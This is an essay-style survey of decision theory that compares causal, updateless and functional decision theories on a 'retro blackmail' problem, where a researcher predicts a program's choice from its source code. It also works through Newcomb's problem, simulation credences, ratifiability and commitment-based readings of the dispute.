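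For retro blackmail in its original form, the gap matters little. If the researcher simulates the original code, the same program runs in two places, which is the case that existing graphs represent best. The doubts raised on Arbital concern more complicated cases. If she reasons about the code instead of running it, one must also assume that her conclusion would have been different if the program's output had been different. Soares and Fallenstein guarantee this by making her a perfect predictor.

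The gap matters more when the blackmailer is fallible. To decide whether to refuse, the agent needs a value for b, the chance that she would threaten it if its program returned "refuse". If she has dealt with many similar agents, it might be able to estimate b from those cases. Otherwise it has to work out how her flawed model of it would have responded to an output that its program may never produce, and neither UDT nor FDT includes a method for this. Agents following either theory refuse when refusing is better for them, provided they are given the right dependencies, but nobody has shown that they would find those dependencies themselves.

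Some newer work states the necessary assumptions without deriving them. MacDermott and colleagues let the person drawing the graph decide whether a change of policy affects the twin. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies learning agents that are part of the environment they model. Classical game theory assumes that the other players' policies stay the same when one player changes its own. The paper instead describes explicitly how the agents' policies depend on each other, and defines an equilibrium in which each agent does as well as it can given those dependencies. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can then be an equilibrium. As with FDT, the result depends on which dependencies the modeller specifies.

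Logicians have made progress on the problem that a contradiction implies everything. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen 2026) uses the example of Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, and "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false. The standard theories of Stalnaker and Lewis make both true. Huang and Wen add worlds in which the laws of logic fail, and a function that selects which worlds to consider for each antecedent. A conditional is true if its consequent holds in all the selected worlds, so an impossible antecedent no longer implies everything.

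This would block the empty proofs that mislead the proof-based algorithm about fixed programs. But Huang and Wen place only a few general constraints on the selection function, such as that the antecedent must hold in every selected world. Anyone applying their logic to retro blackmail would still have to decide whether the researcher predicts payment in the worlds where the agent's program returns "pay".

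## Attempts to reach refusal with causal reasoning

UDT and FDT protect the agent by having it consider what would follow if its program returned an output that the program may be logically unable to return. A causal theorist might hope to avoid such reasoning by finding an ordinary causal route from the agent's choice to the researcher's prediction. Such a route may exist if the researcher predicts by running a simulation, because the agent considering the patch could itself be the simulation.

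### Being the simulation

The published versions of this argument concern Newcomb's problem. The statistician Radford Neal gave one in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). If a predictor simulates your thoughts accurately enough, and if having a mind depends only on how something functions, then the simulation is conscious and you can't know that you aren't it. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Scott Aaronson writes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that this is the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him.

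*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calculates the expected benefit of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem for an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated. Compared with taking both boxes, taking one gains $1,000,000 if the agent is simulated and loses $1,000 if it is real, so the expected gain is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

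The corresponding sum for retro blackmail is a derivation from Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, not a published result. Let s now be the agent's credence that it is the simulation. Suppose that the other instance doesn't patch, and that the agent cares about the real agent's money whichever instance it is. If it is the simulation and patches, the researcher leaves the real agent alone. If it is the real agent and patches, the virus comes anyway and it loses 150. In millions of dollars:

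- Patch: s × 0 + (1 − s) × (−150) = −150(1 − s)
- Don't patch: −100

Patching has the higher expected value when s is above one third. At s = 1/2, its expected value is −75, compared with −100 for not patching, so a CDT agent with even credence accepts the patch.

The case for patching is stronger if the other instance might patch too, because a simulation that declined would then cause the virus to be launched against a real agent that had bound itself to refuse. If q is the probability that the other instance patches, patching is worth 150s − 50(1 − q) in total. The standard calculation sets s to 0, where patching can at best tie with declining, and only if the agent is certain that the other instance will patch. With a small positive s, patching can be better even without that certainty. At s = 0.01, the agent patches as long as q is above 0.97.

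In Newcomb's problem, an agent needs only about a 0.1% credence that it is the simulation to one-box, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. The blackmailed agent needs a much higher credence to patch, because patching costs half as much if it is real as it saves if it is the simulation.

The argument also applies to an agent without the patch that has already received the demand. A simulated agent receives a simulated demand, and refusing it keeps the virus from being released. If the other instance would pay, the calculation is the same as before, so the agent refuses when s is above one third. An agent that expects to pay should think that two instances receive the demand, one simulated and one real, so s is one half and refusing is better. A CDT agent could therefore refuse without choosing among policies if the simulated proof of the virus's release is as convincing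 as the real proof.

### How much credence

If the researcher certainly runs one simulation, a credence of one half in being the simulation seems natural. The right credence is less clear if she might not run any. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor who is right 75% of the time, and model her as tossing a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or fill the box at random. "Halfing" gives each coin outcome a credence of 1/2 and divides that equally among the instances of the agent in that outcome, so the agent has credence 1/4 in being the simulation. "Thirding" sets credence in proportion to the expected number of instances in each position, which gives 1/3. Philosophers have long disputed the two rules in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a coin toss determines whether a person wakes once or twice without remembering the other waking.

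Both credences are far above what one-boxing requires, so the dispute makes no difference there, but it can matter in retro blackmail. Suppose the researcher always predicts perfectly, but there is only a 60% chance that she does so by simulation. Thirding puts s at 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, and halfing puts it at 0.3. An agent that expects the other instance to decline would patch under thirding and decline under halfing.

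A formal result by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein supports thirding. They showed that when all the dependence runs through exact copies of the agent, a CDT agent with thirding credences can always consistently follow the policy that is best in advance. Cooper and colleagues ask how far this result extends to predictors who don't run exact copies.

### A researcher who only reads the code

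Retro blackmail doesn't require a simulation. If the researcher only reasons about the agent's code, the agent can't be a simulation. If the agent knows that she works this way, its probability s of being simulated is 0, and it declines to precommit.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes the same distinction in Newcomb's problem. He thinks CDT correctly recommends two boxes if the predictor sorts people into categories by ordinary observation and looks at how others in each category have chosen, but one box if she simulates their thoughts. He argues that near-perfect prediction of a human would need a simulation, since the choice might depend on whether a memory surfaces or a pencil lead breaks. Aaronson calls the prediction "you-complete" for a similar reason. You could base your choice on anything, even whether a childhood friend's name had an odd number of letters,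 so a reliable predictor would need something close to another copy of you.

A CDT program's decision about the patch is much easier to predict, because the researcher can do the short calculation that determines it without reproducing the rest of the program.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with a prediction even if nobody has simulated the agent. They reason that if something is certain to act exactly as the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as an exact copy. This is hard to accept when the prediction is the last line of a proof. The proof matches the agent's choice, but a proof doesn't deliberate, and it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to suspect that it is a proof.

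They also develop a method that needs no simulations. The agent's credence that it is a given part of its environment depends on how strongly that part's behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy. As long as the response is smooth, a CDT agent with these credences can consistently follow the policy that is best in advance. But in any given problem, infinitely many sets of credences satisfy their definition, and all of them permit the same policies. The credences therefore look more like a way to correct the causal sum than like beliefs about where the agent is.

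The result also allows worse policies that the agent can consistently follow. Suppose the agent can patch itself with probability x, and the researcher reads x from the code. A risk-neutral researcher threatens the agent when x is well below 0.4, and becomes less willing to as x approaches that figure. An agent that is certain it will decline the patch has x = 0. Raising x slightly would cost it money without affecting the researcher's decision, so it can go on declining. The method requires the researcher's response to be continuous, so it wouldn't apply if her decision changed abruptly at 0.4. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems with discontinuous responses, no reasonable theory of self-location lets a CDT agent follow the best policy.

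If a blackmailer knows that a CDT agent will protect itself when it might be a simulation, she can reason about the agent's code without running it and convince the agent that she has done so.

### Whose money the simulation cares about

The researcher will presumably switch the simulated agent off once she has her answer, and it will never own any of the money at stake. If it cares only about what happens to itself, its choice makes no difference to it. Neal considers such a participant in Newcomb's problem and concludes that it should decide as if it were real, in which case CDT recommends taking two boxes. In retro blackmail, a selfish agent that expects the other instance to decline compares −150(1 − s) with the patch to −100(1 − s) without it, so it leaves the patch off for any s below 1.

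Neal finds this selfishness bizarre, because the simulation's thoughts are almost identical to the real person's and it is never sure that it isn't the real person. He even doubts the attitude is coherent, since a self that changes from minute to minute would have equally little reason to care about its own future.

However, the agent needs a good deal of this concern. Suppose the simulation values each dollar of the real agent's money a fraction c as much as the real agent does. At s = 1/2, and with the other instance declining, patching is better only if c is above one half. In Newcomb's problem, any c above one thousandth is enough.

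For a program, c depends on how its programmers wrote its goals. If they told it to maximise the balance of a particular bank account, a simulation of it has the same goal and cares about the real balance. If they told it to maximise the money that the running program itself receives, the simulation has no reason to care about the real agent's losses.

Neal notes that a predictor could easily duplicate an AI running on an ordinary computer, so perfect prediction is much less fantastic for an AI than for a human. But he isn't sure that the right choice is the same for both, partly because it's unclear whether running an AI and its exact duplicate in identical environments creates two conscious beings or only one. If there is only one, the agent can't sensibly divide its credence between the two runs, and its choice takes effect in both at once. The agent would then have a reason to patch,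 but it would be the reason that UDT and FDT give.

### Committing before the beginning

Another proposal changes the moment from which the agent judges its options, but not its beliefs about itself. In an online discussion with Soares, one contributor suggested that an agent should always do what a CDT agent would have wished to precommit to, given a free and magical chance to do so before the universe began. The agent never makes this commitment but acts as if it had.

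No policy the agent adopts during its lifetime affects the original source code, but a commitment made before the code was written could have shaped it, and so shaped both the agent and the predicted instance. From that earlier standpoint, patching leads to 0 and not patching leads to −100, so the agent patches.

An advantage of going back to the beginning of the universe, rather than to some later point, is that adding a trivial early decision to a scenario doesn't change what the agent does later. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) discusses an agent that follows the policy it would have committed to just before the first decision in a scenario. On Thursday the agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans the agent, and on Saturday it faces Newcomb's problem. This agent takes one box, because a commitment on Thursday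 would have come before the scan. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision would have been on Saturday, and it would have taken both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect a causal decision theorist to find it unacceptable that such a trivial addition matters.

The disadvantage is that the agent has to imagine acting before it existed. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who bases the prediction on a person's genes at birth. A causal reasoner would commit to taking two boxes from any standpoint after the birth. It favours one box only if it takes a standpoint before the birth and imagines intervening on its own genes. The original source code is in the same position as those genes, and CDT gives the agent no reason to be guided now by an act it was never able to perform.

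Backdating can also leave the agent worse off. The contributor claimed that an agent following the proposal would choose correctly even if the researcher held code from when the agent followed CDT. But if she cannot predict the later change from that code, she releases the virus. A UDT agent with such a history would pay her. The backdating agent would have wished to commit to refusing before anyone wrote its code, so it refuses and loses $150 million.

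Soares made a different objection, that backdating works only if the correlation between two agents goes back to a common cause. He described two alien species, too far apart to exchange signals, that each build an AI almost as soon as the universe begins. The AIs expand, meet in the middle and play a prisoner's dilemma. Neither could have influenced the other, no matter how early it committed itself, so both defect under the proposal. Soares thinks two such agents should be able to cooperate.

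The contributor replied that defecting is the right answer and that the proposal therefore handles the case correctly. Soares then asked about AIs that inspect each other's source code and find that it happens to be identical. The contributor agreed that an AI should certainly cooperate in that case, but suspected that the connection between agents who are merely similar is usually weak, and negligible between any two people alive today. When the contributor asked whether anyone had worked out how to weigh such connections, Soares said nobody had.

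Identical code is an awkward case for the proposal. When both AIs read each other's code, there may still be a causal reason to cooperate, since each can respond to what it reads. But if one AI learns of the match without reading the other's code, and the other has read nothing, neither could have influenced the other at any time. The only remaining reason to cooperate is the logical dependence between the two programs, which must give the same output.

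Soares meant the alien AIs as a test for an ideal theory, not as a realistic case. The example doesn't show that backdating fails in retro blackmail, because there the agent and the predicted instance both come from the original code and so have a common cause. Backdating would fail against a blackmailer who had never seen the agent's code but happened to write an identical program and used it to make her prediction.

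### Moving the choice to a common source

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. On Neal's account of his view, you have already decided before the predictor makes her forecast. Even if you first consider the question afterwards, doing so only reveals a view that was latent in you. The decision can then cause both the forecast and the act of taking the boxes, so intervening on it changes both.

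In retro blackmail, the corresponding common source is the original code, or whatever in that code settles how the agent responds to the offer of a patch. If the agent's choice is located there, choosing to patch makes the real agent patch and also makes the researcher predict it. This differs from the argument about simulations, as Cooper and colleagues point out for accounts of Spohn's kind. An agent unsure which instance it is thinks that it influences either its physical act or the prediction, whereas on these accounts it influences both at once. The difference shows in the figures for an agent that would otherwise expect the virus, in millions:

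| What the agent takes its choice to affect | Patch | Don't patch |
|---|---|---|
| Its own act only (standard CDT) | −150 | −100 |
| Its own act or the prediction, with even credence | −75 | −100 |
| Its own act and the prediction, through a common source | 0 | −100 |

Neal objects that Spohn's view contradicts the common-sense idea that a person can reconsider an earlier opinion and come to a quite different conclusion. This objection has less force when the agent is a deterministic program, because its original code and inputs determine the result of any reconsidering, and the researcher can foresee that result.

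The original code comes before the agent's act and influences it, but that doesn't mean the agent made its decision when the programmers wrote the code. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion also comes before the act and influences it. If any earlier cause of an act could count as the point where the agent chooses, the agent should give up smoking to avoid having the lesion, which nearly everyone regards as a mistake. A defender of the redrawn graph needs a rule that allows the choice to act on the original code but not on the lesion.

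Under one such rule, the choice has an effect wherever something runs or computes the agent's decision procedure. This includes the original code but not the lesion. But this is FDT's rule, and it also covers programs that match by coincidence, without a common cause. Soares and Fallenstein credit Spohn and Yudkowsky with independently discovering the idea of varying the algorithm's output, and present it as a departure from CDT.

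Whether the redrawn version still counts as CDT depends on how CDT is defined. The agent still intervenes on a node and adds up the effects, as CDT requires. But in the standard theory, the node represents the act available to the agent now, and intervening on it does not change the past. Spohn's version keeps the formula but drops the restriction that made the CDT agent decline the patch.

Soares and Fallenstein remark that the agent's estimate of its copy's choice depends on the causal graph. This is a limited concession, because if a new graph changes only that estimate, and the estimate is the same for both acts, the patch still never has higher expected utility than not patching. For the agent to want the patch, the graph needs a path from its choice to the prediction.

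A causal agent might be unsure whether that path belongs in the graph, and on Lewis's version of CDT it would average over the two possibilities. Suppose the agent has credence g in the redrawn graph, and expects that if that graph is wrong, the virus will come whatever the agent does. The patch is then worth 100g − 50(1 − g) million, so the agent accepts it if g is above one third. But people who disagree about the graph can agree on every physical fact about the code, the researcher and the virus, so it is hard to say what evidence should change g.

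## Whether the loss counts against causal decision theory

A causal decision theorist can also keep CDT and deny that losing $100 million to the researcher counts against it. On this view, the agent chose as well as it could and lost because the researcher exploits agents that reason correctly. Philosophers developed this defence for ordinary blackmail and Newcomb's problem. The loss in retro blackmail is harder to defend this way, because the agent also turns down a free way to protect itself.

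### Good choices and useful dispositions

Schwarz gives a forceful version of the defence in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he later published his criticisms. He starts from what he calls standard lore, that in some situations it would be better to be irrational. In his example, Stormy has found out about an indiscretion of Donald's. If she asks for hush money and he refuses, she will expose him, which would hurt them both and be worse for Donald than paying. Stormy knows this, so she blackmails him. If she knew he was irrational enough to refuse anyway, she would leave him alone.

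Schwarz agrees that Donald would be better off as someone who refuses blackmail, but denies that this makes refusing the right choice once Stormy has made her threat. Refusing at that point only gets Donald exposed, even though a disposition to refuse deters blackmailers. Suppose you could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you were certain never to be in such a situation again. FDT can tell you to refuse, because a person who refuses would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz calls this recommendation "insane", since you can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

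A reader replied to Schwarz that FDT pays small demands if the blackmailer sometimes makes threats no matter whom she is dealing with. Schwarz answered that there could still be a blackmailer reliable enough for FDT to refuse to pay $1. Both are right. If avoiding ruin is worth $100,000 to you, FDT refuses only if the blackmailer threatens people who would refuse less than one hundred-thousandth as often as people who would pay.

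A CDT agent would often like to turn itself into a refuser, and the defence covers this too. With the right incentives, it can be rational to turn yourself into almost anything. Yudkowsky's superintelligence makes it worthwhile to become someone who chooses alphabetically, and a rich eccentric could pay you to become bad at arithmetic. If you took the money, your sums would still be wrong. So anyone who argues that refusing is rational because an agent would gain by becoming a refuser has to explain how this case differs from the eccentric's.

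Whether refusers do better depends on what one compares. An engineer who wants an agent to earn as much as possible over its lifetime will consider which problems it is likely to face, and refusers face fewer threats. Schwarz concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over their lives with FDT. But he prefers to compare agents within the same decision problem, however it came about. Among agents that have already received the researcher's demand, those that pay do better.

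Another reader objected that a refuser can never receive a demand from an infallible blackmailer, so this comparison includes an impossible case. Schwarz replied that he had fallible blackmailers in mind. That reply doesn't apply to retro blackmail as Soares and Fallenstein describe it, because their researcher is a perfect predictor.

Schwarz also describes a case in which he thinks FDT agents lead worse lives. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, and he values even a miserable existence. So FDT recommends having the child. Readers objected that the father's choice wasn't the same unless the father's own existence had depended on the grandfather's choice, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz replied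 that the man only has reason to believe the choices were the same, and asked to see FDT properly applied to the case. Nobody can do that conclusively without a theory of how one output of FDT bears on another.

### Certain outcomes

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) makes the same complaint with a more extreme case. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and taking Right costs $100. A predictor put the bomb in Left because she expected you to take Right, and would have left the box empty if she had expected you to take Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't influence anyone's later behaviour.

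FDT recommends Left. A policy of taking Right costs $100 every time, while a policy of taking Left leads to burning only when the predictor makes a mistake. An FDT agent therefore takes Left unless it would give up more than $10²⁶ to avoid burning to death. MacAskill objects that taking Left violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that someone who is certain what each option will lead to should choose the one with the best outcome. Refusing to pay once the virus is out also violates this principle.

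One defence of FDT, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, stresses that the agent's choice and the predictor's prediction both depend on the agent's decision procedure. If so, a procedure that outputs Left almost never faces a bomb. MacAskill would hardly dispute this, but in his example the agent sees the bomb before choosing.

Others reject the principle because of a case known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him $1,000 once you get there. He has no way to make you pay after you arrive. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, you should then keep the money, but drivers who can predict this leave you in the desert. Many people who would never take Left would pay the driver. Their judgment may partly reflect gratitude or the duty to keep promises, but it makes the principle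 look less secure than it did in the bomb case.

### Protection before the threat

All of these arguments concern someone who already faces the threat, the bomb or the bill. If the CDT agent in retro blackmail makes a mistake, it does so earlier, when it turns down the patch and the researcher has not yet decided anything. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply at that point unless the agent is already certain whether the virus will come.

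The distinction between dispositions and acts doesn't help much here either. Schwarz can say that Donald should become a refuser if he gets the chance and should pay if he doesn't. But the patch offers the CDT agent that chance for free, before any threat, and the agent would pay $49 million to avoid it.

A causal theorist can answer that a disposition is worth acquiring only if acquiring it affects the blackmailer, and the patch doesn't. The agent at step 2 is then like someone facing Newcomb's boxes, and the causal theorist can defend it as two-boxers defend themselves, by saying that its original code left it with worse options than a refuser gets and that it makes the best of them. This reply is consistent, but it will convince only people who already accept it for Newcomb's problem.

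Some causal theorists have a better answer. A choice is called "ratifiable" if it still has the highest causal expected utility once you are certain that you will make it. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, describes a version of the theory that picks the best of the ratifiable options, judged by how well you expect to do if you choose them. He doesn't apply it to retro blackmail, but the sums are short. In millions of dollars:

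| The agent is certain that it will | Value of patching | Value of not patching | Is this choice ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0 | 0 | Yes, because the two tie |
| Not patch | −150 | −100 | Yes |

Both choices are ratifiable, but patching is better because its expected loss is zero instead of $100 million. This version of CDT therefore accepts the patch, even though it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where taking one box isn't ratifiable.

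The result depends on the tie. If the patch cost a dollar or the researcher were fallible, the tie would break and patching would no longer be ratifiable. This version of CDT therefore avoids the loss in Soares and Fallenstein's exact story, but in almost no realistic variant of it.

Schwarz also suggests giving agents different desires. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and Stormy than pay, he should refuse according to CDT. An agent whose original code valued defying blackmailers at more than $50 million would also refuse the researcher. The researcher would see this in the code and leave the agent alone, whether or not it had the patch.

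The programmers would have to build in this pride from the start, because a CDT agent without it would treat an offer of pride as another version of the patch. They would also have to decide how strong to make it. If a blackmailer demanded $1 million and threatened the same virus, the agent's pride would need to be worth more than $149 million, and if the blackmailer were reckless, pride would lead the agent to suffer the full damage. One of Schwarz's readers complained that this approach abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. The approach could still be sensible engineering, but it protects the agent by changing what it wants and leaves open how an agent that wants only money should choose.

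### What the researcher responds to

Any decision theory does worse than some rival in a problem that rewards agents simply for using the rival, as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in "fair" dilemmas, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, and would do, in that dilemma.

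One can test whether the researcher is fair in this sense by changing how a program reaches its decisions without changing what it would do. A UDT program works out the best policy. Another program might contain a single line that makes it patch itself, and a third might pick whichever option comes first alphabetically, with "apply" before "decline". If all three would refuse her, the researcher leaves them all alone. She threatens a CDT program, and also a timid program that pays anyone who asks. The superintelligence that rewards alphabetisers fails this test because it treats two parents differently even though they choose the same box.

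Soares remarked in an online discussion that an adversary needn't simulate the agent and could just check which decision theory it uses. The check is only a shortcut for predicting behaviour, so it doesn't punish the agent for its theory. If a CDT agent were proud enough to refuse to pay, a researcher who wanted money would not release the virus, whereas one who wanted to punish CDT would release it and lose $150 million.

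In the same discussion, a reader asked Soares whether it was cheating to go back to an agent's earlier self to stop it from modifying itself. Soares replied that the adversary doesn't force the agent to do anything. He said the agent could patch itself, but CDT wrongly concludes that it is too late and so fails to recognise the flaw as a flaw. He treated problems that respond to an agent's algorithm and not just its behaviour as a separate question. His reply addresses the charge of coercion, but the two sides disagree about whether it really is too late.

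Schwarz raises a deeper difficulty for the idea of fairness. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the outcome depends partly on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. In retro blackmail, the outcome depends on what the predicted instance does.

An agent that has always run UDT will act the same from now on, in every situation, as a former CDT agent that received the same program in an upgrade nobody could have foreseen. Yet the researcher threatens only the upgraded agent. Her treatment is fair if we compare agents by their original programs, but unfair if we compare them by the programs they run now. Which comparison matters depends on whether an agent may treat its original program's output as its own doing, which is the point in dispute. Schwarz concludes that there is no independent standard by which FDT always wins in fair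 problems. He seems to be right, although the test shows that the researcher is not like someone who pays people to be bad at arithmetic.

FDT's advice can look wrong even in a fair problem. In an example that Schwarz worked out with a reader, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that she paid $20 instead of $10 only because she had worked out that FDT would recommend returning the $9. Under FDT, Fred should return it, because people who do so end up with $11, while those who refuse get only $10. The problem is fair in that Alice responds only to what FDT would have Fred do, but Fred already has the $20 and would be giving up $9 of it.

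### An offer that loses money on average

Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case against CDT that doesn't rest on comparing the agent with luckier agents. In their "Adversarial Offer", a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right 75% of the time.

A buyer who takes a box finds $3 in it only when the seller was wrong. The box is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so a buyer who pays $1 for it loses $0.25 on average, while one who declines loses nothing.

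CDT recommends buying anyway. Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted the first box or the second, and p₀ the probability that she predicted neither. The three add up to 1. The chances of finding money are then:

- First box: p₀ + p₂
- Second box: p₀ + p₁

These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Buying that box has a causal expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the CDT agent buys it. Once it has paid, the agent knows which box it took and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

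This is a different kind of loss from the one in retro blackmail. Everyone, including the causal theorist, agrees that the buyer would have kept its money if it had declined. But in retro blackmail, Soares and Fallenstein think the CDT agent would have lost nothing if it had patched itself, while a causal theorist thinks it would have lost $150 million. So the causal theorist can describe the $100 million as the smallest loss available, but can't say this about the $0.25.

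A defender of CDT could deny that anyone can predict the buyer. But the seller only has to predict slightly better than chance if she adjusts the prize, and she can predict a deterministic program perfectly if she has its source code. Tossing a coin would help the buyer, but a seller who could detect the toss could respond by emptying both boxes.

A more interesting reply is that no option in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable. If you are certain you will take one box, the other looks better, and if you are certain you will decline, both boxes are probably full. In the discussion below his post on dynamic consistency, Schwarz says that an agent with no ratifiable option must remain undecided. Something other than a rational choice then determines what it does, perhaps a process in the brain below the level of deliberation. On this view, CDT never recommends buying a box.

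However, the agent still ends up doing something. If the seller can't predict how the agent's indecision will end, the agent may even make a profit. If she can, an agent that ends up with a box still loses $0.25 on average, and not having chosen the box does little to make up for that loss.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a causal agent that uses several probability distributions and judges each option by the worst of them. This agent buys neither box, because the first is probably empty on one distribution and the second is probably empty on another. It would still decline the patch, because on the worst distribution the virus is certain to come and patching costs an extra $50 million. A causal theorist could therefore repair the theory for the boxes without repairing it for the patch.

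They turn the expected loss into a certain one by adding an earlier step. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The CDT agent expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays. It could have kept all its money by turning down both offers.

Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* answers arguments of this type. Arif Ahmed described a sequence of two choices in which CDT leads an agent to make $125, although a different pair of acts would have made $175. Schwarz replies that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later acts like those of another person. It is no more to blame for a poor sequence than one player in a prisoner's dilemma is for the poor result of both players' choices. On this view, it is sensible for the agent to pay $0.20 on Monday to avoid a mistake it expects to make on Tuesday.

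This excuses Monday's payment, but only by assuming that Tuesday's purchase is a loss worth avoiding. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that what the agent can influence does not change between the two days. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent has a reason to change its mind once the predictor has finished observing it.

Some causal theorists may find such cases too strange to matter. Schwarz says that Newcomb's problem practically never arises in a world like ours. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that if a CDT agent can be induced to give money away, people have an incentive to set up the situation. A reader gave Schwarz a more ordinary example, based on a plane with redundant autopilots. In Schwarz's version, three pilots with the same information fly by majority vote. Each can reason that the other two will agree, so its own vote matters only if something has gone wrong, and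 then the plane should divert. CDT then seems to tell all three to vote to divert, even when nothing is wrong. Schwarz found this perplexing and admitted that the case seemed relatively easy to set up.

### Reading the rivals as theories of commitment

Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions. *Reframing LessWrong Style Decision Theory as Commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that FDT and its relatives are about which commitments it would have been good to make, rather than which choice is rational. It invites readers to make a general commitment in advance to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who does so refuses blackmailers and pays the driver in the desert. In MacAskill's case, they take the box with the bomb out of loyalty to an earlier self.

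This reading removes much of the disagreement about ordinary blackmail. Before the blackmailer examines them, CDT agents already want to commit to refusing. Both sides can agree on what to commit to and what a committed agent will do. They would then disagree only about whether to call the refusal rational or an irrational act that follows from a rational commitment.

Retro blackmail is harder to settle in this way. The general commitment that a CDT agent might consider making at step 2 is the same as the patch. The agent calculates that the best commitment does not cover blackmailers who work from its original code, and making that commitment turns it into son-of-CDT. The essay holds that it is good by definition to commit to whatever would have been good to commit to, but what counts as good depends on whether one considers only causal effects.

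The essay sets this problem aside for humans because nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail for it to matter. That is reasonable for people, but the researcher has the program's original source code and can use it to predict the program perfectly. An agent that has made the full commitment patches itself, while a CDT agent declines to. This difference in behavior would remain even if everyone stopped using the word "rational".

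The commitment reading fits the programmers better than the agent, because they write the original code and can build the commitment into it for purely causal reasons. But they still have to work out what the commitment requires when the agent deals with one that is similar but not identical to it, and for that they need the same account of logical dependence that UDT and FDT lack.

### Blackmailers who commit first

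If losing money counts against CDT, it should also count against the theories that refuse to pay the researcher. In Slepnev's number game, the UDT agent foresees that the human will write 9, so it writes 1 and gets $1 while she gets $9. Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to a first-mover advantage and find it unsatisfactory that an agent can do worse because it is a better predictor.

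A defender of UDT can say that the agent did as well as possible against someone who was going to write 9 anyway, since writing a larger number than it did would have earned it nothing. The two-boxer makes the same defence about the contents of the box. Both sides agree that an agent should make the best of what doesn't depend on its choice, but they disagree about what does depend on it.

Like any stubborn player, the human does well only against people who adapt to her. Two players who both write 9 get nothing. A simple program that always writes 5 would also get nothing against her, but it would get $5 against someone who had read its code and wanted to be paid.

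A blackmailer can copy the human by committing herself to the threat before she learns anything about the agent. If she sets the virus to launch automatically and never looks at the agent's code, she is a reckless blackmailer, and UDT and FDT agents pay her, just as a CDT agent does. Their disposition to refuse deters only blackmailers who consider whether the agent will refuse.

But she takes a risk by not looking. The 60% threshold for a single agent's chance of paying now applies to her victims as a group, so threatening without looking is profitable on average only if more than 60% of victims pay.

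FDT agents can affect this proportion, because each considers what would happen if all of them made the same choice. Suppose that all victims follow either CDT or FDT, and that blackmailers know the mix and what each theory recommends, but can't tell which theory a given victim follows. The CDT agents pay. If more than 40% of victims follow FDT, their refusal would make blind threats unprofitable for a blackmailer who cares only about expected money. The FDT agents therefore refuse, the threats stop, and the CDT agents benefit as well. If fewer than 40% follow FDT, blackmailers make threats even if the FDT agents refuse, so the FDT agents do better to pay.

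A more cunning blackmailer might read the code, see that the agent refuses ordinary threats, and commit to threatening it anyway because she expects it to give in to anyone who has made that commitment. Whether she commits then depends on how the agent treats committed blackmailers. UDT recommends refusing her if a policy of refusal would make such commitments less than two thirds as likely as a policy of paying would. It recommends paying her if she would have committed regardless of the agent's policy.

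The agent has to distinguish blackmailers it could have deterred from those it could not, and both kinds have a reason to claim that nothing could have deterred them. Proof that the virus is out doesn't show why the blackmailer released it. If the agent wrongly concludes that it could have deterred her, it refuses to pay and they each lose $150 million. If it wrongly concludes that it could not have deterred her, it pays, and so is the kind of agent she was hoping to find.
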